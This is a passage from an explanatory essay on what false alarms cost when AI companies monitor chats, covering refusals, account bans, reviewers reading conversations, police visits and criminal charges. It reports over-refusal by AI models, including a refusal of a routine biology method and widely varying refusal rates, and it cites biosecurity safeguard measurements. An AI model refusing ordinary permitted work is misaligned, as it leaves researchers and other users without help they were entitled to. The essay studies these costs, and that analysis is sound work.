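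Officers who did visit would probably find a depressed person who needed a different kind of help. If they found someone working on a biological weapon, they might not realise it, because nothing in the house would have to look as obviously dangerous as a gun.

None of the known referrals involves a person who wanted everyone dead, but OpenAI hasn't broken down its 200 or more cases, so some of them could. A report about such a person would be most useful if it linked the wish to something they had done. If the user mentioned a job in a laboratory, an order from a supplier or a date, the reviewers could give the police a fact to check.

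## What false alarms cost

If a company mistakes a novelist for a killer, she may be delayed for a few minutes, lose her account or be detained, depending on what the company and the police do next.

| Response | Who bears the cost of a false alarm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer | The user | Usually, by rephrasing the question or using another model |
| Refusal | The user, and anyone waiting for the work | Usually, apart from the lost time |
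| Closed account | The user | Sometimes, on appeal |
| Staff read the conversation | The user, and anyone the user wrote about | No |
| Police visit | The user, their household and the officers | No |
| Criminal charge | The user and their family | Only partly, since an acquittal doesn't give back time in jail |

### Weaker answers and refusals

Someone whose question trips the filter on Claude Fable 5 can edit the question and try again, according to Anthropic's help pages. But Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

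Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research a routine method for preparing clinical samples, and reported the results in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the answers. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open models scored between 60% and 85%. One of the two best answers cost five cents and took less than four minutes. The refusal barely hindered the researchers in this case, though the test was a single question graded by the man who wrote it.

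Other researchers can probably switch as easily, because models differ so much. Weidener and colleagues found that refusal rates for the same biology requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. But switching is harder for a laboratory that has built its software around one model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". No published survey seems to count the projects that biology filters have delayed.

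A small share of heavily affected users can change whether a filter is worth its cost. Suppose a filter takes up two hours a week of a professional biologist's time, which at $60 an hour comes to about $6,000 a year, and costs everyone else it flags $1. In the earlier example of a billion users, stopping a dangerous person was worth $1 million and the classifier raised about 11,000 false flags for each true one. The filter would still be worthwhile if 1% of the people flagged were such biologists, but not if 2% were.

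Filters also get in the way of people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some prompts in independent evaluations or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators withheld their test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

A poor answer may hurt people in distress more than it hurts other users. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the model it tested seemed to withdraw as users disclosed more signs of risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 81% had received generic or repetitive answers, and receiving them more often was associated with worse reported outcomes. The survey can't show that the answers caused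 the outcomes, but it is a reason not to assume that a stock reply to a suicidal person is harmless.

### Closed accounts

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In the same period, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. These figures cover every kind of violation, including signing up from an unsupported country, so we can learn little from them about people the company mistook for would-be killers.

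The appeal figures don't give the overall error rate either, because many people who lose an account wrongly may open one with a competitor instead of appealing, while those who do appeal may be unusually likely to have a good case. If 3% of the bans had been wrong, about 43,500 people would have lost their accounts by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a much higher total of 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, so even a low error rate could now affect many people.

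Users banned by Anthropic can still log in to export their data, according to the company's page on appeals. In a 2021 case that didn't involve an AI chatbot, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and the company reported him and closed his account. He lost his phone number and years of emails and family photographs. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022.

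### Strangers reading private conversations

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy services, so it has an interest in that result. If a reviewer reads such a conversation because of a false alarm, the loss of privacy can't be undone, and other users who hear about it may become more guarded.

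Evidence from outside AI suggests that people censor themselves when they think they are being watched. The legal scholar Jon Penney studied 32 months of visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. In a 2016 paper, he reported that views fell by about 20% after the June 2013 disclosures about American government surveillance. He could not control which readers heard the news, so some of the fall may have had another cause. Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a field experiment with a representative sample and found that data surveillance causes self-censorship, though they did not study chatbots.

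The evidence about chatbots is thinner. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, found that some people avoided disclosing things directly when they discussed their mental health, because they worried that developers might read what they wrote. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% said they turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's and had nobody to watch him if she was admitted to hospital. If people like her came to fear the same consequences from a chatbot, they might stop talking to it too. But only 6% gave distrust or fear of the system as their main reason, and the survey left out anyone who had already given up on AI.

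No study seems to have measured whether people with dark thoughts have become more guarded since OpenAI and Anthropic started reporting users to the police, or whether novelists now avoid asking chatbots about violence. American schools that monitor pupils' writing offer a rough comparison. A pupil in Vancouver, Washington, had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. She said she was glad the school was being safe but thought it could be "a bit much". The software flagged about 10% of the district's pupils in a year. An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) covered more than 1,200 alerts over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 triggered by homework.

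### Police visits and criminal charges

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said that reporting users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The statement appears in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page the law firm Edelson uses to find clients to sue the company. OpenAI had an interest in defending its silence, but the concern is reasonable.

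A visit can also end in hospital. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts from school software over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). That is about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have needed urgent care, but the figure doesn't show how many.

Police very occasionally shoot the person they came to check on. Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025), in *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, identified 2,454 people whom American police shot between 2015 and 2020 in encounters involving mental health or substance use. About two-thirds died. Nineteen per cent were not described as threatening anyone else. Ninety-one of the shootings, about 15 a year, followed a wellbeing check.

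When police shot and injured someone, the shooting was 74% more likely to be fatal if it followed a wellbeing check than if it followed a report of gunfire (Medical Xpress, 2024). This comparison leaves out all other visits, so it doesn't mean that a wellbeing check is more dangerous than a call about gunfire. *Developing Community Co-designed Scenario-Based Training for Police Mental Health Crisis Response* describes lethal force as exceptionally rare, though police disproportionately kill people with a history of mental illness.

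Ward and colleagues don't give the number of wellbeing checks, so the risk per visit is unknown. If American police made a million a year, about one in 66,000 would end in such a shooting. With two-thirds of those fatal and each death valued at $10 million, the risk of death would add about $100 to the cost of a visit, which is small compared with the $10,000 assumed earlier. But officers told that someone is planning a massacre may arrive expecting violence. If that made a shooting 100 times as likely, the risk of death alone would cost about $10,000 per visit.

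A company could mistake many people for killers. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure that Varadarajan and colleagues cite. For a billion weekly users, that is 1.5 million people. If a system mistook one in 1,000 of them for a danger to others and the company reported everyone it misjudged, it would report 1,500 people in a week, compared with the little over 200 referrals that OpenAI made in three months.

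People can be charged even when nobody was in danger. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in an online chat with classmates, and her school's software flagged it. Her mother said in UNB's *Students face arrests and office calls over AI surveillance false alarms* that the girl was arrested, interrogated and strip-searched within hours, and spent the night in jail. A court could also convict the Florida woman who wrote threats to Claude, even if she never meant to carry them out.

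### What false alarms cost security

False alarms also take up the time of people who could be looking for real threats. Officials in Lawrence dismissed roughly 80 alerts a month. A reviewer who dismisses nearly every case may start to dismiss them too quickly. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the system that American platforms use to report child abuse images. That research found that the volume and poor quality of reports had overloaded the police. Violence referrals are far fewer, but they could cause the same problem if companies started reporting everything that alarmed them.

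False alarms may also drive dangerous people to models that nobody monitors. In the example of a billion users, about one in 118 people still flagged after human review was dangerous. If half the dangerous users went elsewhere or learned to keep quiet, and the harmless ones carried on, that share would fall to about one in 235. The company would do the same work to find half as many dangerous people.

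Users who left after a refusal could find more permissive models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology requests, and that closed models were only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in ability. Nobody can monitor a copy of an open-weight model on a user's own computer. Constantinides and Quick show how easily a refusal can lead people to switch models, but nobody has established how many have switched or whether any meant harm.

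### Can companies make mistakes cheaper?

Defenders of monitoring can accept that false alarms are common and still argue that companies can make each one less harmful by allowing appeals, storing data for less time and responding more mildly at first.

Anthropic's figures show that appeals reverse some bans, but appeals are much less useful against a police report. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies, and none of the companies said whether it would tell users after reporting them. Someone the police looked into and then dropped might never learn there was anything to contest.

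Storing chats for less time would limit the damage from a leak or a later misreading. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after a user deletes them, and that one company may keep flagged conversations for two years and safety scores for seven. No published study seems to test whether people speak more freely when a company promises to delete their words sooner. Early deletion could also hurt users, because a full conversation might prove that an alarming message came from a story.

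The best evidence for milder responses comes from biology filters, where users get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic's revision cut the number of these fallbacks by about 85%. For people in distress, the evidence is mixed. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey preferred a chatbot to acknowledge what a suicidal person had said before listing crisis resources. But people whose chatbot suggested professional or crisis support more often were no more likely to contact a professional. People whose chatbot suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. People who have friends may get that suggestion more often, though, so a company would have to vary the advice at random to find out whether it works.

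Cheon and colleagues recommend sending people who might harm only themselves to crisis services instead of the police. They also want a separate legal rule on whether prosecutors can use a reported conversation to punish its writer. This would let the police act on a warning without turning every mistaken report into a possible conviction, though no AI company can adopt that rule by itself. Ward and colleagues want clinicians involved more often, and found that non-police responders of any kind were present at only 1% of the shootings they studied. That doesn't prove that clinicians prevent shootings, because the study didn't count visits that ended peacefully.
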